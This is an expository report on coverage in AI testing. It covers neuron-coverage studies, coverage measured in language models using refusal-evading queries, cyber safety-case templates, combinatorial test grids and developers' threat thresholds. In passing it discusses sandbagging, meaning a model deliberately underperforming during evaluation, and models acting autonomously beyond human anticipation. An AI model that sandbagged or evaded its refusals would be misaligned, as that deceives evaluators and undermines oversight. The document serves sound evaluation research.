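Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effects of deliberately trying to increase neuron coverage. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across a layer. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total. They used eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered a car.

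They judged the suites on three properties. Defect detection was the share of images that fooled the network. Naturalness was how realistic the images looked according to two automatic scores. Output impartiality was how evenly the network's answers were spread across the possible classes, since a suite that leads to only one or two answers leaves most of the network's behaviour untested. For each property they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage and counted those of at least 0.7 as strong.

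| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Impartiality suffered because images of some classes activate more neurons than others. A search for higher coverage therefore pushed images towards those classes.

Some of the negative correlations with defect detection may arise because a search with two goals will often do worse on the first than a search with only one. With no added term, the adversarial methods fooled the networks 65 per cent of the time on average. The rate fell to 53 per cent with the weakest version of the term and 35 per cent with the strongest. The correlations with defect detection also varied between networks, and for ResNet56 five of the eight were moderately positive. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned specifically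 against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, but did not call it useless.

### Coverage and robustness

When a programmer tests new code and fixes a bug, the program usually improves. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it on the inputs it got wrong. Several groups checked whether retraining on inputs that raise coverage makes a network more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to its input.

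In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 networks and retrained each one on three sets of adversarial examples, for 100 networks in all. They found no correlation between the increase in coverage and the change in robustness, apart from one negative relationship.

Dong and colleagues also compared coverage and robustness across the networks. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively (between −0.16 and −0.29) with a score that estimates how large a change is needed to fool a network. This comparison is less informative about testing, because they ran the same tests on every network trained on a given dataset. It shows whether networks that activate easily are more robust, but a tester wants to know whether one set of tests is better than another for the same network.

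Yan and colleagues addressed that question more directly. In each of ten rounds, they added 250 images that increased coverage to a network's training data and retrained the network on the enlarged set. Coverage grew, but none of their 11 measures of robustness improved steadily. Networks retrained on DeepHunter's images also remained almost defenceless against the gradient method. Training against the gradient method likewise gave little protection against DeepHunter's images.

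Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and an additional collection of satellite images, and confirmed the main results. As a control, they divided the altered images that a network got wrong into those that raised coverage and those that did not, then retrained networks on each group. If coverage made a failed test more valuable, the first group should have produced better networks. They found no significant difference on any of the 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The test could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

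Kim and colleagues point out that most of these studies are limited because they treat adversarial examples as the faults to be found. Developers also make mistakes in the training code or choose unsuitable settings, and there is little evidence on whether neuron coverage helps to find the resulting faults. The case against neuron coverage is therefore strongest for image classifiers and small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

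### Why a neuron is not like a line of code

A programmer writes each statement in a program for a purpose. If no test has run a statement, the tester can read it, work out its purpose and write a test for it. Nobody designs an individual neuron for a purpose, and the tester usually can't tell from an inactive neuron what kind of input is missing.

A program statement also either runs or does not, while a neuron's output varies continuously, so the threshold for counting a neuron as active does not correspond to any division in the network. Yan and colleagues suggest that a network's behaviour may depend on the whole pattern of outputs rather than on which individual neurons are active. If so, a tester can activate every neuron without testing most of what the network does.

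Pei and colleagues imagine a simple network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A clown's red nose activates both, and the network might misclassify the clown as a car. Pei and colleagues use the example to show why random tests are not enough, but it also illustrates the problem with neuron coverage. An ordinary face would activate the nose neuron and a red car would activate the red one, so those two pictures would give full coverage of the two neurons without revealing the mistake about clowns. Software testers have the same difficulty with combinations of conditions, but they can at least list the conditions.

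The tests can also have the same gaps as the training data. Developers often split one dataset at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. If the dataset contains no pictures taken at night, the network may never develop neurons that respond specifically to darkness. Tests could then activate every neuron without including a night scene. For the same reason, code coverage could not reveal that the pump lacked a battery alarm. Measures such as k-multisection coverage are especially prone to this problem, because they take each neuron's normal range from the training data.

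### Neural Coverage and its critics

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues accepted many of the criticisms of the older measures and tried to design a better one. They listed eight requirements for a measure, including that it use the neurons' continuous outputs without a threshold, account for how neurons vary together, and need no settings that a tester has to choose. Their measure, Neural Coverage, was the only one to meet all eight.

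To calculate it, a tester runs the whole test set and computes the covariance of every pair of neurons in each layer, which measures how much their outputs rise and fall together. The score for a layer of m neurons is the sum of the absolute values of these covariances, including each neuron's own variance, divided by m². The tester then adds up the scores for all the layers. A higher total is supposed to mean a more varied test set.

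With only one neuron, this is the variance, which fell from 100 to 62.5 in the earlier example when the tester added two tests. Kim and colleagues also shuffled standard test sets 20 times, recalculating the score each time, to see how much the order of the tests matters in practice. On a simpler set of images, the lowest score was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent.

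Kim and colleagues found two further problems. Adding up the layers gives a total that mostly reflects the last one, which contributed more than 89 per cent in every network they examined. Adding up the entries of the covariance matrix hides how the neurons are related. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. If the first varies with the second and the second with the third, each with a covariance of 1, the entries sum to 16. They also sum to 16 if only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. Kim and colleagues suggest using the matrix's determinant instead, which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second, but they accept that this would not fix the more basic faults.

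Kim and colleagues also questioned some of the evidence for Neural Coverage. Yuan and colleagues had ranked several test sets from better to worse in advance, then checked which measures agreed with the ranking. One low-ranked set consisted of images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers. When Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a network, this supposedly weaker set detected 46 of them, while the ordinary test set detected 44. The difference is small, but it shows that the assumed ranking can be wrong.

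Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped invent surprise coverage, a rival measure, but the reviewers' main objection does not depend on which measure is better. Dividing outputs into sections gives testers a fixed list of items to cover, so the score cannot fall and has a maximum. Yuan and colleagues lost both properties when they removed the arbitrary divisions. The reviewers still think Neural Coverage could help guide automatic test generation, where a tester mainly needs to know which of two inputs is more promising. They do not object to how Yuan and colleagues designed their experiments on this use.

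### Coverage inside language models

Several of these measures require too much storage to be practical for language models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes to store a model's internal states for 8,000 queries, which amounted to about 0.0002 per cent of the training data. They judged k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage impractical because these require a record of how the model behaves on its training data. They kept five measures, including neuron coverage, top-k coverage and Neural Coverage.

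They tried these measures on four open models, from 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions, then added either 500 paraphrases of those questions or 500 queries designed to get around a model's refusals. They reasoned that a good measure should rise only slightly for the paraphrases, which test nothing new, and much more for the other queries. The figures below are average increases, measured in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.

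| Measure | 500 paraphrases added | 500 refusal-evading queries added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 15.23% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.50% | 17.37% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.02% | 32.99% |
| Cluster-based coverage | 24.09% | 45.88% |
| Neural Coverage | 2.77% | 44.03% |

The number of top-k patterns rose by about a third in both cases, matching the increase in the number of queries. As in the image experiments, it measured little more than the number of tests. Zhou and colleagues considered neuron coverage and top-k coverage the most effective because they separated the two kinds of query and gave fairly stable results across the models. Neural Coverage separated the two kinds more sharply on average, but the size of the effect varied widely from model to model.

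This result is more favourable than those of most of the image studies, but coverage may have risen simply because queries that evade refusals often have an unusual form. Coverage also rose in two models that had no safety training, and so no trained refusals to evade. Zhou and colleagues did not report how coverage changed when they added 500 new ordinary questions, which would have shown how much any new material raises the score. The result also depended on the type of layer they measured. In the other main type, the same refusal-evading queries raised neuron coverage by only 2.96 per cent on average.

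The threshold also remained a problem. Zhou and colleagues chose a different one for each model, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest, because the models' outputs differ so much in scale. Coverage figures therefore cannot be compared directly across models. They tested whether coverage responds to different kinds of query, but not whether a set of tests with higher coverage would reveal more of what a model can do.

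Counting concepts instead of neurons might be an improvement. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large list. People can often tell what a feature represents, such as a chemical term or a type of programming error. An evaluator could run a set of test questions and look for features that none of the questions activated. Unlike an unlabelled neuron, an inactive feature with a clear meaning would suggest what to test next.

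That would answer only part of the objection to neuron coverage. The autoencoder learns its features from its training text, so it can miss concepts that are rare in that text. The feature labels are interpretations and may be wrong. Most importantly for dangerous capabilities, a feature can be active when a model merely reads about a subject. A trivia question about fermentation might activate a fermentation feature without showing whether the model could help someone fix a failed batch.

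### What a new measure would need to show

The studies of neuron coverage suggest how to test any new coverage measure before relying on it. Researchers should compare test sets of the same size, as Chen and colleagues did. Otherwise, they may only be measuring how many tests each set contains. They should also check that the result holds under reasonable changes to the settings, because the results for surprise coverage did not. If a tool uses the measure to search for faults, they need a comparison like Yang and colleagues' to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the search.

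Kim and colleagues recommend testing each measure on many kinds of fault, preferably real ones that developers have encountered. No comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet, so they suggest planting artificial ones in the meantime. They also warn against assuming in advance that one test set is better than another, unless the first contains all of the second.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could run a similar trial on coverage measures based on lists of tasks or threat actors. A developer could train a model in several harmless but unusual skills, such as reading an invented cipher, and keep them secret from the evaluators. The evaluators would then build test sets of equal size with different levels of coverage. If the sets with higher coverage found more of the hidden skills, this would suggest the measure is useful. The trial would be less informative if planted skills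 were easier to find than those a model picks up in ordinary training. Software researchers face the same uncertainty when they use planted bugs in place of real ones.

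## How a coverage argument is built

Evaluators cannot yet measure coverage inside a model, so they have to argue for it. They list the ways the model could help someone cause harm, choose tests for each, and defend both the list and the tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. Its authors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute.

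The template is for an inability argument. The developer starts from the broad claim that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk and replaces it with narrower claims until test results can support them. Some replacements are decompositions, which split a claim into parts, such as one claim for each serious kind of attack. Others are substitutions, which exchange a claim for one about something similar. For example, a developer might replace the claim that the model can't find real vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a set of practice exercises.

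Each replacement depends on a side claim, the assumption that a breakdown into parts is complete or that a substitute is fair. If a side claim is false, the conclusion can be wrong even if every test result is accurate. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, stated reasons why a claim might be false despite its evidence.

### From overall risk to a risk model

A full safety case would first divide risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI. This division depends on a side claim that the list includes every major domain and that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support this claim with standard methods of hazard analysis and outside assessments, including some by governments. They leave this step out of their template, which covers only cyber risk.

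The second level divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Conventional attacks use well-understood techniques that have already been observed, so evaluators can list them and test for them. Novel attacks would use speculative AI abilities in ways not yet known, so evaluators can't write tests for them. The developer instead relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note two defeaters: harm could arrive faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

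The side claim here is that conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for it because they consider the two opposites, which would make the claim true by logic. But the definitions in their appendix leave out techniques that a researcher has published but no attacker has used. Such a technique is not novel, because it is already known, and not conventional, because nobody has observed it in use. A developer could close the gap by defining "novel" as everything that isn't conventional, but these techniques would then be left to monitoring after release, even though evaluators could have tested for them beforehand.

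At the third level, the developer divides conventional attacks into risk models, each of which specifies a threat actor, a method of harm and a target. In the template's main example, the AI model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The template has seven tiers of threat actor, from a novice with no technical skills to a state that can spend up to $1 billion and years on one operation. Uplift means raising an actor to a higher tier, in this case at least that of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

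The developer should test at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, but does not have to test every one. The side claim is that this selection is justified, which risk modelling by authoritative outside bodies or external review of the developer's own work can support. The defeater is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a list drawn from public sources may omit them.

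### From proxy tasks to results

At the fourth level, the developer replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, so a computer can grade the answer. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. Each has thresholds that correspond to the abilities of different threat actors. The side claim is that a model scoring below the threshold on either set poses no concern under this risk model.

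The fifth level supports that side claim by splitting it into two parts. The exercises must predict success at the real task, and the thresholds must match what each type of actor could do without the model. Evidence can come from experiments with people at each skill level or from experts' estimates. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly. Another is that abilities can interact, so scores on separate exercises may not accurately reflect the model's overall ability.

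This level needs a side claim that only the choice of tasks and the thresholds matter. Goemans and colleagues leave this as an unsupported assumption, and it could easily be false. Ten realistic exercises with a well-placed threshold may still be too few to separate a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

The sixth level lists evaluation setups. The model can work alone, work with occasional hints from an evaluator, or help human participants in an uplift trial. These setups cover different routes to harm, since a skilled attacker might achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model. The side claim is that the chosen setups address the risk model, and it rests on expert opinion.

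The seventh level contains the results and independent checks for errors. Its side claim is that the evaluators did not under-elicit, meaning they drew out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires. The template divides under-elicitation into two kinds. Evaluators might put in less effort than the threat actor could, or the model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Evidence against both includes records of the elicitation work and the results of further training on the tasks. The last side claim, that these are the only important kinds of under-elicitation, is another unsupported assumption.

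Goemans and colleagues end by asking whether evaluators have identified all the relevant risk models and how many setups are enough. They call this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. They also note that the template treats each claim as true or false, although developers will have varying degrees of confidence. If an argument rests on six independent assumptions and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each, the chance that all six hold is only about 74 per cent.

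### The assumptions that evaluators should declare

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identified much the same weak points and proposed making them a matter for regulators. Both authors were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. For tests of an existing model, they list three assumptions that need justifying:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
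- A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

The second assumption is demanding because it requires success at the proxy to be necessary for success at the real task. It fails if the real task can be done without the tested skill.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, because evaluators then need to find only what human attackers could find. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might find routes that no human would. Predicting the abilities of future models takes further assumptions, including that easier "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones and that the gap will be long enough for evaluators to notice.

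Under their proposal, developers would have to publish their assumptions and justifications for expert review, and stop development if the justifications were inadequate. Goemans and colleagues treat a missing justification as a subject for further research, but under this rule it could be a reason to stop development. Developers are still far from such openness. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that developers do not give customers a safety case for the model itself, which customers could use to argue that their own systems are safe.

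A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least certain capabilities, but can never set an upper limit on them. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from examples in a prompt. Evaluations also cannot reliably forecast the abilities of future models or reveal threats that nobody has thought of.

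Barnett and Thiergart still leave room for inability arguments in cases of misuse. In these cases, the developer needs a limit on what attackers can get out of the model, which may be well below what the model could do under ideal conditions. The evaluators must be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They have an advantage if they can train the model further or remove its safeguards and attackers cannot, but they lose it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. They can probably outperform amateurs, but it is much harder to know whether they can outperform a state, because states keep their abilities secret.

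### Objections from safety engineering

Aviation and nuclear engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did, and some specialists in the method think the AI versions have lost important parts of it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the claim in Goemans and colleagues' template that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, because the template attaches evidence directly to this claim without an argument connecting the two.

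Monitoring, a revision policy and an emergency plan show that the developer would react to a novel attack, but not that the model poses no risk of one. To get from the first claim to the second, the developer would have to argue that any harm would develop slowly enough for the reaction to work. The template lists harm that develops too quickly as a defeater.

Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests. They argue that AI developers rely too heavily on looking for problems in the finished model and finding none.

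Goemans and colleagues had already acknowledged that decisions before release also need assurance. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes its template as a proof of concept and says a full safety case would also cover matters such as safety culture and staff training. Both largely concede the critics' point. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for documenting training runs partly provide what the critics want.

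Evidence from development could make up for some gaps in test coverage. If a developer removed virology papers from the training data, it would have a reason, regardless of the choice of test questions, to expect the model to have weak virology skills. But such evidence is weaker for AI than for aircraft, because nobody designs most of a language model's abilities.

Other critics doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss the view of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that the danger is in writing one to approve a decision already made.

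AISI is itself cautious about how far the template can go. It considers the argument good for models with low enough abilities, but says confidence should fall as scores approach the thresholds. Models have moved quickly in that direction. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

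### A grid of 480 cells

Suppose an evaluator accepts the template's structure and wants to know how many tests it requires. An invented example has four factors, each with a short list of values:

- **Threat actor (4):** technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert.
- **Pathway step (6):** research the target, find a flaw, exploit it, spread through the network, avoid detection, cause disruption.
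- **Task type (5):** answer a question, compare plans, write code, fix something that has failed, run a long project.
- **Elicitation level (4):** plain prompts, careful prompts with repeated attempts, tools and agent software, further training.

Choosing one value from each list gives a cell, such as an apprentice using tools to fix a failed attempt at finding a flaw. There are 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 480 cells. If each took a week, one expert would need more than nine years to cover them all.

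Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every small combination of values instead of every cell. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of a given size that appear in the tests. A single test in this grid covers six pairs, because its four values can be paired in six ways.

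| What the tests must include | Number of items | Fewest tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 19 | 6 |
| Every pair of values | 134 | 30 |
| Every triple of values | 416 | 120 |
| Every cell | 480 | 480 |

Covering every pair takes at least 30 tests, because the six steps and five task types form 30 pairs and each test covers only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 120, because the actors, steps and task types form 120 combinations. Both minimums are achievable here. To cover the triples in 120 tests, the evaluator can number the values in each list from 0 and write one test for each combination of actor, step and task type. The elicitation level for each test is the remainder when the sum of its three numbers is divided by 4.

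A set of 30 tests could therefore cover 100 per cent of pairs while running only 6 per cent of the cells and covering at most 29 per cent of the triples. All these figures depend on the lists. If a reviewer pointed out a missing fifth type of actor, the grid would grow to 600 cells, and an evaluator who had tested all 480 would fall from 100 to 80 per cent coverage with the same tests. The percentage does not measure whether the lists are complete, so the argument still needs its side claims.

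### Whether a few factors are enough

Software testers have evidence that testing small combinations of conditions finds most faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure, and compared the results with earlier studies. The failure of the pump alarm, which stayed silent only when the pump was running, the line was blocked and the bag was empty, would involve three conditions.

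Tests of every pair of settings would have detected 97 per cent of the flaws in the medical device recalls that had enough detail to classify, and the most complex needed four conditions to trigger. For an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective for a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where it detected only about half of the bugs in two of the four categories.

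NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If every failure involves at most t factors, then testing all combinations of t values is in a sense as good as testing everything. Nobody knows t in advance, so NIST recommends testing combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. This can require far fewer tests when a program has many inputs. For example, 20 inputs with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four inputs.

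The invented grid has only four factors, so covering every combination of four means running all 480 cells, and an evaluator who followed NIST's advice would save no tests. The method becomes more useful if evaluators split elicitation into separate choices, such as whether to give the model a search tool or let it check its own work. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings.

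Researchers have begun to use combinatorial testing on language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), but it is much less clear that the interaction rule applies to them. Kuhn and colleagues assumed that inputs have a small number of distinct values and that behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The second assumption fails for an AI agent working on a long project, because each action changes what it can do next. The factors in the grid are also much vaguer than a pump setting, so two tests in the same cell might require quite different skills.

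An evaluator of dangerous capabilities is looking for a success, which may require the right user, tools and kind of task all at once, whereas one wrong condition may be enough to cause the failure a software tester is looking for. Larger combinations of conditions could therefore matter more in capability evaluations than in software testing.

*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of the method on AI models, using harmless questions about pictures. Wan and Wang degraded each picture in one of five ways, such as blurring, and each question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four levels of strength, giving 400 combinations. They ran all 400 on four models, so they could work out which failures any smaller set of these tests would have found.

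They first set aside the questions that a model got wrong when only the picture or only the text was degraded. The two Qwen models got more than a quarter of the remaining questions wrong under at least one combination of picture and text degradation. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of values found, on average, only 53 and 57 per cent of these questions. Testing the strongest degradations first found 65 and 68 per cent. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models found about 80 per cent, and ordering the combinations by the same model's failures on other pictures did about as well.

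Removing the simplest failures first made this a hard test for pairs, and the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters. Even so, covering every pair missed more than two-fifths of the vulnerable questions. If the results carry over to dangerous capabilities, evaluators should choose cells partly based on where earlier models succeeded.

Some evidence on AI agents is more favourable to small combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components that help a model work as an agent, such as tools and planning. A formula that added up each component's separate effect explained 91.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and including a term for every pair did not improve it enough to justify the added complexity. But a formula can predict average scores well and still miss a rare combination in which a model succeeds at something dangerous.

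### Testing only the easiest risk models

Two further arguments can shrink the grid much faster. The first justifies testing only the easiest risk models, here the ones with the technical non-expert, which reduces 480 cells to 120. Goemans and colleagues argue that an AI model that cannot enable these basic scenarios is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This works if any AI model that could enable the harder scenarios could also enable the easier ones, because failure on the easier ones then implies failure on the harder ones.

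Models do tend to learn component skills before the tasks that combine them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked small models through training on simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and on composite tasks that chain them together. Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its components. In the other 22, the model reached the required accuracy on the composite task before at least one of its components, so a tester who stopped after the model failed that component would have missed a skill it already had.

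The strongest current models are uneven too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, found a correlation of only 0.42 between the task scores of its two leading models. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a task that is easy for one model will be easy for the next. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the first model to complete an expert-level cybersecurity task, at a time when models completed apprentice-level tasks only half the time on average. That model may have done better than average on the apprentice tasks, but an evaluator who gave it only a few of them could have found no dangerous capability.

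It can also be hard to say which risk model is easiest. The template ranks actors by skill, but the argument depends on how much the AI model has to contribute. Suppose a non-expert cannot do any of the six steps alone, an expert can do all but the fourth, and the model can do only the first and the fourth. With the model's help, the non-expert completes only two steps and the attack fails, while the expert completes all six. The expert needed less help from the model, despite being the more advanced threat actor.

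Testing each step separately would solve this problem, because the non-expert's tests would show that the model can do the fourth step. Separate tests would not help if only an expert could use the model's answer. For example, the model might suggest five ways to carry out a step, only one of which works, and a non-expert might not be able to tell which. Anthropic's crop exercise suggests that expertise sometimes matters less than this example implies, but only five teams took part.

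Starting with the expert would not solve the problem either, because a model that adds nothing to an expert's work may still help a beginner.

An evaluator can at least check the argument on each new model by adding some tests from the harder cells. If the model succeeds at any of them after failing the easier ones, the evaluator can no longer use the shortcut for that model. A few failures on the harder tests would support the argument but not prove it.

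### Testing only the strongest elicitation

The second argument is that a model that fails with the best possible elicitation would also fail with anything weaker. If so, the evaluator needs to test only the strongest of the four elicitation levels. Alone, this argument also reduces the grid to 120 cells, and the two arguments together reduce it to 30.

This argument is safer than the first when the stronger method includes everything in the weaker one and the additions do no harm. An evaluator who gives a model a hundred attempts will see every success that would have appeared in the first ten. Adding tools and agent software can do harm, by distracting a model or using up its budget. In *More Is Not Always Better*, every addition to the best set of components lowered a small Llama model's score on one benchmark. For models with 70 billion parameters, some smaller set matched or beat the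 full set in all six conditions tested.

How well aids combine also depends on the model. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, measured the effects of two aids separately and together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the combined gain was 51 percentage points less than the sum of the two separate gains. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 9 points less, a difference that was not statistically significant. The more capable models did nearly as well with either aid as with both, so using both was unnecessary but did not hide an ability.

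Wan and Wang's study shows how a strongest-first rule can fail when the levels are not nested. A stronger setting did not include the weaker test, because it changed different letters in the question. A Qwen model answered some questions correctly under every change applied alone and under all 25 of the strongest combinations, but it still got 11 to 14 per cent of those questions wrong under some other combination. Further training can create the same problem in a capability evaluation. If the training examples demonstrate a poor method, the model may learn it and stop using a better one that it would have found with a plain prompt.

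Evaluators can reduce this risk by running several strong setups and counting the best result on each task. Using two levels instead of one in the grid would raise the number of remaining cells from 30 to 60, which is still only an eighth of the total.

The 30 cells that remain after both arguments cover only 53 of the 134 pairs, while a different set of 30 tests could cover them all. Neither set is reliable if the model's abilities are uneven enough. Suppose the model is dangerous only when an expert uses tools to fix a failed attempt at one particular step. The 30 remaining cells all involve a non-expert and further training, so none of them tests this case. A set of 30 tests that covered every pair, with the values assigned at random, would include it one time in sixteen.

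## Coverage of threat actors and uplift pathways

Developers narrow the range of attackers considered when they write their safety frameworks, as evaluators do when they test only non-experts. The frameworks' thresholds usually concern either a person with limited skills or an AI system acting alone. Evaluators design tests to fit these thresholds, so they may not test for a type of attacker that a framework leaves out.

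### The attackers that thresholds describe

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six developers as of January 2026. The forum is an industry body, and all six developers are members. In the table, a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, and a hardened target is one with strong defences.

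| Developer | Attacker named | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyber operations | Finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None | Enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | Additional expected harm at severe scale from high-impact attacks |
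| Meta | None | Automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks, automated zero-day attacks on well-secured popular software, or widespread economic damage from fraud |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Exploiting major vulnerabilities (low skill), or new strategies against hardened targets (expert) |
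| OpenAI, High | None | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | Working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack planned and run from only a general goal |

The forum finds broad agreement on two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with little cybersecurity training carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a whole attack without human help. However, developers do not say how much uplift counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and they have no common standard for a well-protected target. Two developers could therefore see the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed what looks like the same threshold.

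Highly skilled and well-funded attackers, such as state-backed hacking groups, get much less attention. Only Microsoft mentions them, in its Critical tier. Four of the six developers don't specify any attacker. Their thresholds could in principle cover state-backed groups, but evaluators have to decide for themselves whose skills, budget and patience to simulate.

Some of these thresholds have since changed. OpenAI still used its Critical wording when it assessed Astra in August 2026, but Anthropic adopted a new policy in February. Anthropic's first system card under that policy, for Claude Mythos Preview, summarizes findings on two thresholds for autonomous AI systems and two for chemical and biological weapons, but none for cyberattacks.

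Anthropic's weapons thresholds distinguish attackers by skill. CB-1 covers people with basic training, while the wording of CB-2 extends to moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic concedes that, on a literal reading of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already give such teams "significant help" by making them more productive. But it counts only a major step change, like the one a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. It therefore placed Mythos Preview below CB-2, though it remained uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

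### Skilled attackers and large numbers of attackers

It makes sense to start with novices because there are far more of them and they have the most to learn. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that state-backed groups may get less immediate value from a model and may pay more attention to international norms. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that experts in neighbouring fields will use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that specialists in the relevant field will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

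An evaluator who reports only relative gains would miss that a small one for a skilled actor can add more expected harm than a large one for a novice. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a destructive attack from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, and a state team's chance from 40 to 50 per cent. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the state team's by only a quarter, but the novice gains 0.09 percentage points and the state team gains 10. One state team therefore adds as much expected harm as about 110 novices attempting the same attack.

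Slightly improving the abilities of many attackers can also add up to a lot of harm. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to disrupt a hospital's computers and 1 per cent succeed. If a model raises the success rate to 1.5 per cent, the number of successful attacks rises from 100 to 150. A trial with 76 people in each group would probably miss the difference, since both rates would produce about one success per group. Trials also tell people to attempt the task, so they cannot measure whether a model leads more people to try.

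The forum lists this cumulative effect as an open question for thresholds. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to including it, because many small attacks could add up to expected harm "at severe scale". But to apply that wording, an evaluator must estimate how many attackers there are and how often they act, which can't be learned from testing the model.

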